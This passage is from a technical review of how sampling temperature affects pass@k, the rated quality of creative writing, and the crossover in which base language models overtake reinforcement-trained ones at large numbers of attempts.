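so the sign of the slope is the sign of a weighted average of m, with weights p(1 − p)^(k−1). Going from k attempts to a larger number l multiplies each weight by (1 − p)^(l−k). This factor is larger for hard problems, so the weighted average shifts towards them. Under the condition, m is at least as high there, so the average cannot drop. If more heat does not hurt at k attempts, it does not hurt at l attempts either.

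Suppose also that each benchmark curve A_k has a single peak. At the best temperature for k attempts, the curve for l attempts is then still rising or at its peak, so the best temperature for l is the same or higher. The theorem determines only the sign of the slope, not its size. The benefit of raising the temperature need not grow with k, and the slope can shrink rapidly as the probability of solving most problems approaches 1.

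Jeong's paper is theoretical and contains no measurements on a language model. Researchers can test its condition by estimating each problem's success rate at neighbouring temperatures, but this is difficult for hard problems, where a few successes in a thousand samples leave it very uncertain how the rate changes with temperature.

There is some reason to expect the condition to hold often. Jeong considers an idealised temperature that acts on the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. Raising this temperature increases p when the correct answers score lower than the model's average answer, and decreases p when they score higher. The correct answers to an easy problem are usually among the model's highest-scoring answers, while those to a hard problem tend to rank lower. The temperature profiles partly support this, since the best temperature was higher for harder problems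 in three of the four models.

### Two examples, one in each direction

Jeong's first example has two equally large groups of problems, whose success rates change in a straight line between T = 0 and T = 1:

easy: p = 0.60 − 0.30T

hard: p = 0.25 + 0.15T

Real profiles look different, but straight lines keep the algebra simple. At every k, the easy problems do best at T = 0 and the hard ones at T = 1. With one attempt, the average success rate is 0.425 − 0.075T, so T = 0 is best. For larger k, setting the slope of the average to zero gives

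(0.75 − 0.15T) / (0.40 + 0.30T) = 2^(1/(k−1))

The left side is the failure rate on a hard problem divided by the failure rate on an easy one. The 2 on the right appears because the easy problems lose success twice as fast as the hard ones gain it. At k = 2 the solution lies below zero, so T = 0 is still the best available temperature. After that the optimum climbs:

| Attempts k | Best T | pass@k at T = 0 | pass@k at the best T |
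|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.757 | 0.766 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.876 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.972 | 0.990 |

As k grows further, the right side of the equation approaches 1 and the best temperature approaches 7/9, or about 0.78, where both groups have a success rate of 0.37. At very large k, nearly all remaining failures come from whichever group has the lower success rate, so the best temperature is the one that makes the two rates equal. At k = 10, moving to the best temperature removes about two thirds of the failures, although it lowers the single-attempt success rate from 0.425 to 0.375.

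In the reverse example, one fifth of the problems have p = 0.70 − 0.60T and four fifths have p = 0.20 + 0.60T. The average success rate is 0.30 + 0.36T, so T = 1 is best for one attempt. The best temperature falls to 29/30 (0.97) at k = 2 and 13/18 (0.72) at k = 3, and approaches 5/12 (0.42) as k grows.

The best temperature falls as attempts increase because the group that was easier at T = 0 becomes the harder one at high temperatures. At T = 1, it succeeds only 10% of the time, while the other group succeeds 80% of the time. More attempts still shift the weight to the problems with low success rates. Above T = 5/12, raising the temperature lowers the success rate on those problems and raises it on the easier ones, so the condition fails.

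Something similar could happen on a real benchmark if its hard problems needed much longer answers than its easy ones. Long answers start to break down at lower temperatures than short ones do, so raising the temperature could reduce the success rate proportionally more on the hard problems, and the best temperature might then fall as k grows. Chen and colleagues and Döderlein and colleagues observed it rising with k, but that is an empirical result for the models and benchmarks they used and does not follow from the definition of pass@k.

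### Solving different problems at different temperatures

When problems have different best temperatures, dividing the attempts among several temperatures can improve pass@k on the benchmark as a whole. On any single problem, it cannot beat making every attempt at that problem's best temperature.

In a simple example, a model gets 20 attempts at each of two problems. At a low temperature, it solves the first problem with probability 0.1 per attempt and never solves the second. At a high temperature, the probabilities are reversed. Using either temperature for all 20 attempts at each problem gives an average pass@20 of 0.44, while using each temperature for 10 of them gives 0.65.

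Wu and colleagues argue that real benchmarks behave like this. They sampled four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, on five benchmarks, and counted a problem as solved if any answer at any temperature from 0 to 1.2 was correct. This raised the share of solved problems by an average of 7.3 percentage points over 1,024 samples at T = 0.6. The gain was 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where the model already solved 97% of the problems, and 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM. They note that weak models sometimes solve Hi-ToM problems for spurious reasons, so the largest gain is among the least reliable. For AIME problems that a model got right in at most 3% of its attempts, they had GPT-5 check the reasoning and discarded lucky answers.

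The 7.3 points combine any benefit of mixing temperatures with the benefit of taking more samples. The baseline had 1,024 samples, while the mixed condition had 12,289, with 1,024 at each of twelve temperatures and one at T = 0. A problem counted as solved if any sample at any temperature succeeded. If a problem has p = 0.0003 at every temperature, the model has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts and a 97% chance in 12,289, even though temperature makes no difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the expanded set of solved problems takes about twelve times the computation.

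T = 0.6 is a common default, but it may also be a poor baseline for so many attempts, because the best single temperature at k = 1,024 could well be higher. Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they added temperatures one at a time. They needed fewer temperatures to reach the full set of solved problems if they started from the highest, and the lowest contributed so little that they dropped 0.1 to 0.3 from their final method.

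Their equal-budget comparison is more informative, but it covers only Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. Extending the run at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 samples solved no more problems after GPT-5 had rejected answers that were correct by luck. Spreading the samples across temperatures gained 6.67 points, or two of the 30 problems. That is half the 13.3-point gain for the same model and benchmark in the main comparison. The result is evidence that mixing temperatures can help at a fixed budget, but it is not enough to estimate the gain in general.

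### How much mixing adds to a well-chosen temperature

Orly and colleagues made the comparison at equal budgets throughout, using their measured temperature profiles. If K_j attempts go to temperature j, and p_ij is the success rate on problem i at that temperature, the average failure rate over n problems is

(1/n) Σ_i Π_j (1 − p_ij)^K_j

The task is to choose numbers K_j that add up to k and make this average as small as possible. If the K_j can be fractions, the problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum and a computer can solve it quickly. Good whole-number solutions are close to the fractional one. The result is the best way to divide k attempts when the division has to be the same for every problem.

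The optimal division of attempts among temperatures beat any single temperature used for all k by about 10% for at least some values of k. Its advantage was much smaller over a single temperature chosen separately for each k. The even split across the temperature range that Wu and colleagues propose did slightly worse than the single temperature tuned for each k. Most of the apparent benefit of mixing temperatures therefore comes from avoiding one that is wrong for the number of attempts.

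Splitting attempts between temperatures gains little because a single compromise temperature can do as well. Suppose that in the two-problem example, the model has p = 0.06 on both problems at some intermediate temperature. Twenty attempts there give a pass@20 of 0.71, compared with 0.65 from splitting. If p is only 0.04 there, pass@20 is 0.56 and splitting is better. Splitting halves the number of useful attempts on each problem, so it beats the compromise only if each specialised temperature more than doubles the success rate. Orly and colleagues derive this factor of two for small success rates and two problems with profiles of the same shape, and show that the reasoning holds approximately in less symmetrical cases.

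Real problems of similar difficulty seldom need such different temperatures. Orly and colleagues define a problem's efficient range as the temperatures at which its success rate is at least half its maximum. As problems get harder, these ranges narrow and overlap less, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardness. One temperature usually still lies within the efficient range of most hard problems. Easy and hard problems can need more widely separated temperatures, but at any given k, only problems with hardness near k have much effect on which temperature is best, so a single temperature has to suit only those problems.

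Someone choosing a temperature therefore needs to know the number of attempts more than the exact difficulty of the problems. To test this, Orly and colleagues randomly changed how much the easy and hard problems counted, chose temperatures for the distorted benchmark, and applied them to the original. Even under the strongest distortions, about 90% of the chosen temperatures lost less than 10% of performance.

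Mixing temperatures could help more with larger models than the four tested, or with a more varied collection of tasks. Splitting attempts evenly across temperatures also always places some of them near a good temperature, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody has measured which single temperature works best.

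## Temperature and the rated quality of creative writing

People or a judge model (a language model instructed to grade text) have to rate a story, because no program can check whether it is good. They may rate the story's novelty (how much it differs from other stories), coherence (how easy it is to follow) or overall quality, and a change in temperature can raise one of these ratings while lowering another. Some studies also ask raters how varied a set of stories is, but a varied set does not necessarily contain a good story.

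### When more variety makes the best story worse

Suppose a writer asks a model for five stories at a low temperature and five at a high one, and a reader rates them out of 10:

| Temperature | Subjects | Ratings | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Five versions of a lighthouse keeper's last night | 7, 7, 8, 7, 7 | 7.2 | 8 |
| High | A lighthouse, a trial, a beekeeper, a lost astronaut, a page of gibberish | 6, 5, 7, 4, 1 | 4.6 | 7 |

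The high-temperature set is much more varied, but its average story and its best story are both worse. A higher temperature improves the best story only if it makes very good stories more likely, and more variety doesn't always do that.

A higher temperature can also lower the average and still pay off for someone who asks for enough drafts. Suppose every draft scores 7 at the low temperature, while at the high one 90% of drafts score 5 and 10% score 9. The expected score of the best draft is then:

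| Drafts k | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

The low temperature is better for up to five drafts and the high one for ten or more, even though there is only one writing prompt. With pass@k on a single problem, the best temperature never depends on k. The difference is that an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, while a story can be good to many degrees. If ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and p_s is the probability that a draft scores at least s, the expected score of the best of k drafts is

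1 + Σ_{s=2}^{10} [1 − (1 − p_s)^k]

Each term in the sum is the pass@k of the task "write a story that scores at least s". One writing prompt therefore works like a benchmark of nine problems. The hardest problems are reaching the highest scores, and asking for more drafts gives these problems more weight. Experiments are needed to determine whether a higher temperature makes top scores more likely.

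### Small gains in novelty

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B (2023) the prompt "Write a story." They sampled at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2.0, choosing only among the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Thirty-six non-experts each rated five of the 31 stories on five-point scales. They rated novelty and typicality against the story the model produced with greedy decoding. They also rated cohesion (how well a story's sentences and events fit together) and coherence.

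Novelty rose by 0.308 points per unit of temperature (standard error 0.138), and coherence fell by 0.240 points per unit (standard error 0.122). Going from the lowest temperature to the highest therefore raised novelty by about 0.6 points and lowered coherence by about 0.5 points. Typicality and cohesion did not change significantly.

Both effects are small and only just statistically significant. The experiment used one prompt and at most five stories per temperature, and inter-rater reliability averaged 0.64, slightly below the customary minimum of 0.7. Because novelty meant difference from the greedy story, samples taken near T = 0 were almost certain to score low on it. Peeperkorn and colleagues did not ask raters to judge overall quality, so their data cannot show whether the extra novelty was worth the lost coherence.

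Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Discussion*, found no gain from raising the temperature on a different creative task. They asked GPT-3.5 for unusual uses of everyday objects such as forks, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and had ChatGPT score the answers from 1 to 5 for originality and elaboration. The answers shared less wording as the temperature rose, but the scores hardly changed and in some cases fell. From T = 1.6, the output included nonsense such as unrecognisable symbols.

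Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues gave several copies of the model different roles, such as futurist or environmentalist, and had them discuss the task at T = 1. The average originality score given by ChatGPT rose from 3.47 to 4.44, and the human raters' average rose from 2.50 to 3.84.

### Human ratings up to T = 3

Nguyen and colleagues collected human ratings at higher temperatures to test min-p, the sampler that sets its cut-off relative to the most likely token. They gave Llama 3 70B the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at T = 1, 2 and 3. Fifty-four people rated sets of three short samples for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. With the looser of two truncation settings, average quality fell between T = 1 and T = 3 from 8.0 to 7.6 for min-p, from 7.7 to 7.1 for top-p, and from 8.0 to 6.8 for untruncated sampling. Diversity ratings barely changed,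 and min-p's average was 7.7 at both T = 1 and T = 3.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p beat top-p in all settings. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that this conclusion came from one statistical test on pooled data, which can only show that min-p was better on average. The pool also included top-p with a threshold of 0.1, which is so strict that the three stories were nearly alike and got diversity ratings of about 2. In separate tests on the looser setting, the only advantage for min-p that remained statistically significant after correction was in quality over untruncated sampling at T = 3. In their written comments, more raters preferred untruncated sampling than preferred min-p.

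In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the ratings they had left out and ran a second study. They argued that the first one had understated the differences because the software applied temperature after truncation and because raters overlooked incoherent text. One passage sampled at T = 3, which included the phrase "water cascader down massive cavern", had received 7 or 8 out of 10. The new study applied temperature first, told raters to penalise incoherence, and showed them one complete story per setting. These are the average quality ratings (untruncated sampling appeared twice, with a different story each time):

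| Sampler | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 7.4 and 7.2 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Min-p 0.05 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

The temperature at which quality collapses depends on how strictly the sampler truncates. At T = 2, lowering the top-p threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 changed the output from gibberish to one of the better stories in the study. But no story at T = 2 or 3 was rated higher than the best one at T = 1.

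Ratings of untruncated sampling at T = 2 fell from 7.9 in the first study to about 1 in the second. The order in which temperature and truncation are applied cannot explain this drop, because it makes no difference when no tokens are cut. The stricter instructions in the second study may explain part of it. The software in the first study may also have applied a cut-off by default.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p led in the second study only under conditions where it scored lower than it did at other settings, so someone who wants the best story gains nothing by choosing it. They also found an apparent error in the published table, which gives min-p a diversity rating of 7.80 at T = 2 where the raw data give 5.80. Nguyen and colleagues still print 7.80 in their revised paper, though they acknowledge that min-p's scores at high temperatures can be lower than those achievable at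 low ones. The second study supports the claim that min-p reduces the harm to stories when the temperature is too high, but it gives no reason to use such a temperature.

Smaller differences in the table mean little. Everyone rated the same story for a given setting, so the standard errors, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, reflect disagreement among raters and not how much ratings would vary between stories from the same setting. Top-p 0.9 may have scored higher at T = 2 than at T = 1 only because the one story generated at T = 2 happened to be better. The diversity ratings are also hard to interpret. Untruncated text at T = 3 received the minimum diversity rating of 1.0, although random text is extremely varied by any statistical measure. The raters evidently didn't count variation in unreadable text as diversity.

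### What model judges prefer

A model judge can compare far more stories than a group of volunteers. Nguyen and colleagues reported about 700 comparisons for most of nearly 40 sampler settings, using a small open model, openchat-3.5, as the writer and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each setting competed against untruncated sampling at T = 1, so a win rate of 50% means a tie:

| Setting | Win rate |
|---|---|
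| Greedy decoding | 46.6% |
| T = 0.8, no truncation | 49.3% |
| T = 1, min-p 0.05 | 52.0% |
| T = 1.5, min-p 0.1 | 56.5% |
| T = 1.5, min-p 0.1, another seed | 52.9% |
| T = 1.5, min-p 0.02 | 44.8% |
| T = 1.5, top-p 0.9 | 2.1% |

The 56.5% is the highest result across all the settings, and the highest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate. A repeat with another random seed gave 52.9%, which is compatible with a tie given the margin of error of 3.7 points. Other settings with T = 1.5 and a strict min-p cut-off won about 53%. A temperature of 1.5 may therefore improve these stories slightly if truncation is strict, but the advantage over T = 1 with min-p is at most a few points.

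Nguyen and colleagues also had an OpenAI model score stories by two other small models from 0 to 10. Averaged over three min-p settings, the creativity scores were:

| Model | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Originality scores fell similarly, from 5.7 at T = 0.5 to 2.0 at T = 3 for the Llama model. If higher temperatures produced more original ideas, this judge's scores did not reflect them, perhaps because the surrounding text was so poor.

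*Min-k Sampling* (2026) extends the range to T = 10 with a sampler designed to keep the cut-off from loosening as the temperature rises. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged the sampler's creative writing against greedy output. Some randomness seems to improve on greedy decoding, but the highest win rate, 58.6% for Llama 3, again came at an ordinary temperature, T = 1. At T = 10, win rates still reached 52.8%.

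### Originality in base models

Training appears to affect originality more than temperature does. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 70B with two models trained from it, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. Both had supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and Tulu-Full also had reinforcement learning. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems 720 times, choosing the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred. A statistical model used these choices to rank the 15 poems on each topic.

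| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If the models were equally original, this would happen by chance about once in 81 experiments. But its poems were the least popular overall, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so people did not tend to prefer the more original poems.

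The published examples show how little the trained models' writing can vary. Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine and neurotransmitters.

West and Potts did not test whether a higher temperature would make the trained models' poems as original as the base model's. They tested higher temperatures on a simpler task, picking a random integer from 0 to 10, where the trained models chose 7 far too often. They raised the temperature of the 8B trained models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, and more of the probability went to output that was not a valid number. Poems may respond differently to a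 higher temperature.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the loss of variety to typicality bias, a systematic tendency of annotators to favour familiar text when making the judgements used in preference training. If annotators choose the more familiar of two equally good stories even slightly more than half the time, preference training makes familiar stories more likely. This would be consistent with pleasant poems being more popular than original ones.

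Their remedy leaves the model and the temperature unchanged. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the prompt asks the model for several responses at once, each with a probability, and a program then draws one response according to those probabilities. A model asked for one story opening might almost always produce the same opening about a lighthouse, but asking for five makes it write four others. The model generates the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would actually produce each opening.

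Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, on simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request reached a coverage of 92.8% with GPT-4o and 92.4% with Llama 8B, while the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 77.6% and 89.3%. Coverage measures how much of the range of possible answers a model produces, so this comparison does not show which method gives better stories.

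Prompting can produce variety without randomness in the choice of tokens. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and steers the model towards different ones. Its stories at T = 0 differed in meaning about as much as ordinary samples at T = 1. Producing variety this way avoids the improbable tokens that make text incoherent at high temperatures.

### Choosing the best of k drafts

Pass@k applies unchanged to creative writing when one person judges drafts by a fixed standard. If an editor would accept 5% of a model's drafts, the chance of at least one acceptable draft among 20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The temperature with the highest acceptance rate is best for any number of drafts, as with a single mathematics problem. If the editor wants the best story rather than an acceptable one, the best temperature can change with the number of drafts.

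The result may not carry over to another editor. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, individual raters' originality scores had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the average of the other raters. People's elaboration scores also correlated more strongly with answer length (0.83) than ChatGPT's did (0.43). When asked how a donkey and a horse are alike, the model once answered that both might accompany humans on interstellar missions. Ten people gave this answer an average of 3.88 out of 5 for elaboration, and ChatGPT gave it 1.

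Extra drafts help less when the judge is unreliable. Suppose the quality of drafts and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. The best of ten drafts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in quality, but the judge's pick is only 1.54 × r above it, or 0.77 when r is 0.5. If a higher temperature lowered average quality by one standard deviation without changing the spread, this judge's pick from ten drafts would on average be worse than a single draft at the lower temperature.

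When r is near zero, choosing among drafts is no better than picking one at random. West and Potts found a correlation of −0.08 between preference and originality, which suggests that someone who wants an original poem should not let a typical reader choose it. A judge that favours familiar prose is worse, because it tends to reject the unusual drafts that a higher temperature is meant to produce.

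## Base models overtaking reinforcement-trained models at large k

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy on the first attempt and still leave it solving fewer problems when it gets many attempts. Take a benchmark of two problems on which training changes the success rates like this:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Trained | 0.8 | 0.0005 |

Training more than doubles the success rate on problem 1 and divides the rate on problem 2 by 40. The average pass@k over both problems is then:

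| Attempts k | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.501 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The trained model leads for up to six attempts, and the base model overtakes it at the seventh, which is called a crossover. With seven attempts, the base model solves problem 1 about 92% of the time, so the trained model has only a small advantage there, and the base model's better odds on problem 2 outweigh it.

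At 10,000 attempts the trained model almost matches the base model, because training made the solution to problem 2 rare but didn't remove it. An experimenter who stopped at 256 attempts would have an 88% chance of never seeing the trained model solve problem 2, and might conclude that it no longer could.

### Earlier sightings

Signs of this pattern appeared before 2025. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the group's average. It compared an instruction-tuned model with a reinforcement-trained version on two benchmarks. Reinforcement training improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. The paper attributed this to the model becoming more likely to give correct answers that were already among its probable ones, without gaining fundamental capabilities.

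In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k can start to fall before any reinforcement learning. It fell rapidly as supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore it. The experiments were small, using a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. A follow-up, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), recovered some of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1 by interpolating between the weights of an early and a late fine-tuning checkpoint.

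### The comparison on mathematics

Yue and colleagues made the pattern prominent in April 2025 by testing many more models and tasks. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, all true base models. The trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only for a correct final answer. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with strong results on AIME24, the 2024 AIME competition.

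They sampled every model with a top-p threshold of 0.95, a limit of 16,384 tokens and T = 0.6, which a temperature sweep had suggested suits both kinds of model. They drew 1,024 answers per problem for AIME24 and AMC23, another American competition, and 128 for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. For a sixth benchmark, Olympiad, they drew 128 answers per problem from the Qwen models and 1,024 from the weaker Llama model.

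The base models received the same prompt as the trained ones, without worked examples, and often responded with unformatted or nonsensical text. Part of the trained models' lead at k = 1 may come from having learned the expected format. But a prompt that suits the trained model handicaps the base model at every k, so it cannot explain why a base model overtakes a trained one at large k.

On all six benchmarks, the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of the trained model at k = 128. On AIME24, Oat-Zero and DAPO were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased.

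Success rates on individual problems changed much as in the two-problem example. For the 7B model on Minerva, training increased the number of problems with success rates near 1 and reduced the number with rates such as 0.1 or 0.2. But the number of problems the model never solved also grew.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the experiment with two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B. After training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, both were more accurate on MATH500, but their pass@k at large k did not improve.

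### Code, images and a larger model

Correct final answers in mathematics can be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Programs are much harder to guess because they must pass every unit test. The crossover appeared again on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for CodeR1-Zero, a 7B model trained on 12,000 programming problems. It also appeared on LiveCodeBench for DeepCoder-14B, at the time the strongest openly available coding model trained with RLVR.

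For visual reasoning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on MathVista and MathVision. They removed the multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right answer within a few attempts. The original model again solved more problems than the trained one at large k.

The starting models in the code and vision comparisons had already been fine-tuned, so they were not base models in the usual sense. CodeR1-Zero started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and DeepCoder from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These results show that reinforcement learning can lower pass@k at large k even after other training, but they don't compare the trained models with models trained only to predict text. If the earlier fine-tuning had lowered pass@k, as it did in the experiments of Dang and colleagues, a comparison with the original base model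 could have shown a larger loss. Distillation could instead have raised pass@k, in which case the comparison could have shown a smaller loss.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model near the frontier of mid-2025, Magistral Medium, which Mistral had trained from Mistral Medium 3 using only reinforcement learning. At k = 1, it solved about 7 more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 than its starting model, and about 8 more of the 30 on AIME 2025. The gap narrowed steadily as k grew. They took this to suggest that their conclusion extends to stronger models, but a narrowing gap is weaker evidence than a crossover, because two curves also converge when both models approach the share of problems that either can solve.

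### The effect of longer training

The published models differ in their data and settings, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own training. They split Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Each entry gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

| Training steps | Training problems | Test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
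| 0 (base) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the 2,000 training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points, or 58 problems. On the 821 test problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Pass@256 fell at every measurement on both Omni-MATH sets, so a single unlucky run of samples is unlikely to explain the drops.

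Most of the gain in accuracy on the test problems came early. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4. With 256 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 58 passes over the training set, so the model may have been fitting those problems. Some of the later drop in pass@256 could come from repeating a small training set too often, which a developer with more problems could avoid.

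On MATH500 at k = 256, the trained model still solved five more problems than the base model (1 percentage point) after 150 training steps, but one fewer after 300 steps and four fewer after 450. Gaps this small could easily reverse if the models answered the same problems again.

### Six algorithms, one pattern

Yue and colleagues then trained the same model with five other reinforcement learning algorithms. These are the results on the Omni-MATH test problems and on MATH500, again as pass@1 and pass@256:

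| Model | Test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 / 69.2 | 75.2 / 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 / 67.5 | 73.5 / 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 / 69.2 | 75.0 / 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 / 69.7 | 75.4 / 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 / 67.0 | 75.6 / 96.4 |

At k = 256, all six trained models solved between one and six more of the 500 MATH500 problems than the base model did. Three of them, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++, were also slightly ahead on the Omni-MATH test problems. Yue and colleagues write on their project page that base models catch up "without exception" and eventually surpass the trained ones. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they claim only that trained models do not surpass base models at large k. Even this weaker claim does not hold for MATH500 at k = 256. In a LessWrong discussion, *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize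 reasoning capacity*, one reader estimated from the plots that the curves for RLOO would cross at about k = 512.

Yue and colleagues compare the algorithms by their sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if the trained model solved as many problems on the first attempt as the base model does in 256. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the scores in the table give gaps from 41.0 points for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax. Yue and colleagues conclude that all six algorithms are similar and far from optimal. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark, and on MATH500 it is only 21 to 23 points. Zero is also a demanding target, because the base model's pass@256 includes problems that it solved once by luck.

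### Penalties and larger groups

Adding a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) to the training left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The penalty might be expected to preserve rare solutions, because it lowers the reward as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the base model.

The usual KL penalty does little to protect rare answers, because it averages over the trained model's own answers. Suppose a model drops an answer that had a probability of 2% and spreads that probability proportionally over its other answers. The KL divergence is then only −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, which lowers the reward by about 0.00002 at this coefficient. This may explain why the penalty didn't help, but it doesn't explain why pass@128 got worse.

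The other change is to sample more answers per problem during training. GRPO gives answer i in a group the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer in the group is wrong, none is better than the average and the group provides nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason why standard RLVR struggles to go beyond the base model, since the problems that most require new reasoning are the ones that provide no signal.

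In the two-problem example, a group of eight answers from the base model contains at least one correct answer 94% of the time on problem 1 but only 15% of the time on problem 2. With 32 answers, problem 2 rises to 48%. When Yue and colleagues increased the group from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They could run only 220 steps with the larger groups, and pass@1 had not yet levelled off. In their main run, pass@256 fell as training continued, so the shorter training may account for some of the improvement.

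### Which problems each model solved

Yue and colleagues conclude from these experiments that RLVR makes solutions the base model can already produce more frequent, without creating new ones. Their evidence is that the trained model solves almost no problem that the base model cannot solve, and that the base model assigns a high likelihood to the trained model's answers.

For the first finding, they counted a problem as solvable if at least one sample was correct, and compared a SimpleRLZoo model with its base model:

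| Solved by | AIME24 (k = 1,024) | MATH500 (k = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Base model only | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Trained model only | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither model | 23.3% | 3.0% |

The 13.3% of AIME24 problems that only the base model solved is just four problems. If each problem solved by only one model were equally likely to be solved by either, the base model would get all four about 6% of the time. MATH500 provides better evidence, with 18 problems solved only by the base model and 5 only by the trained one. In a published excerpt of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, four were solved only by the starting model and one only by the trained model.

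The set of problems each model solves also depends on the number of samples. Yue and colleagues gave the base model 1,024 attempts at the five MATH500 problems that only the trained model had solved, and it solved all of them. They do not report giving the trained model more attempts at the 18 problems it had missed. A model with a success rate of 0.0005 on a problem has a 94% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, so the trained model may be able to solve some of those 18, though rarely.

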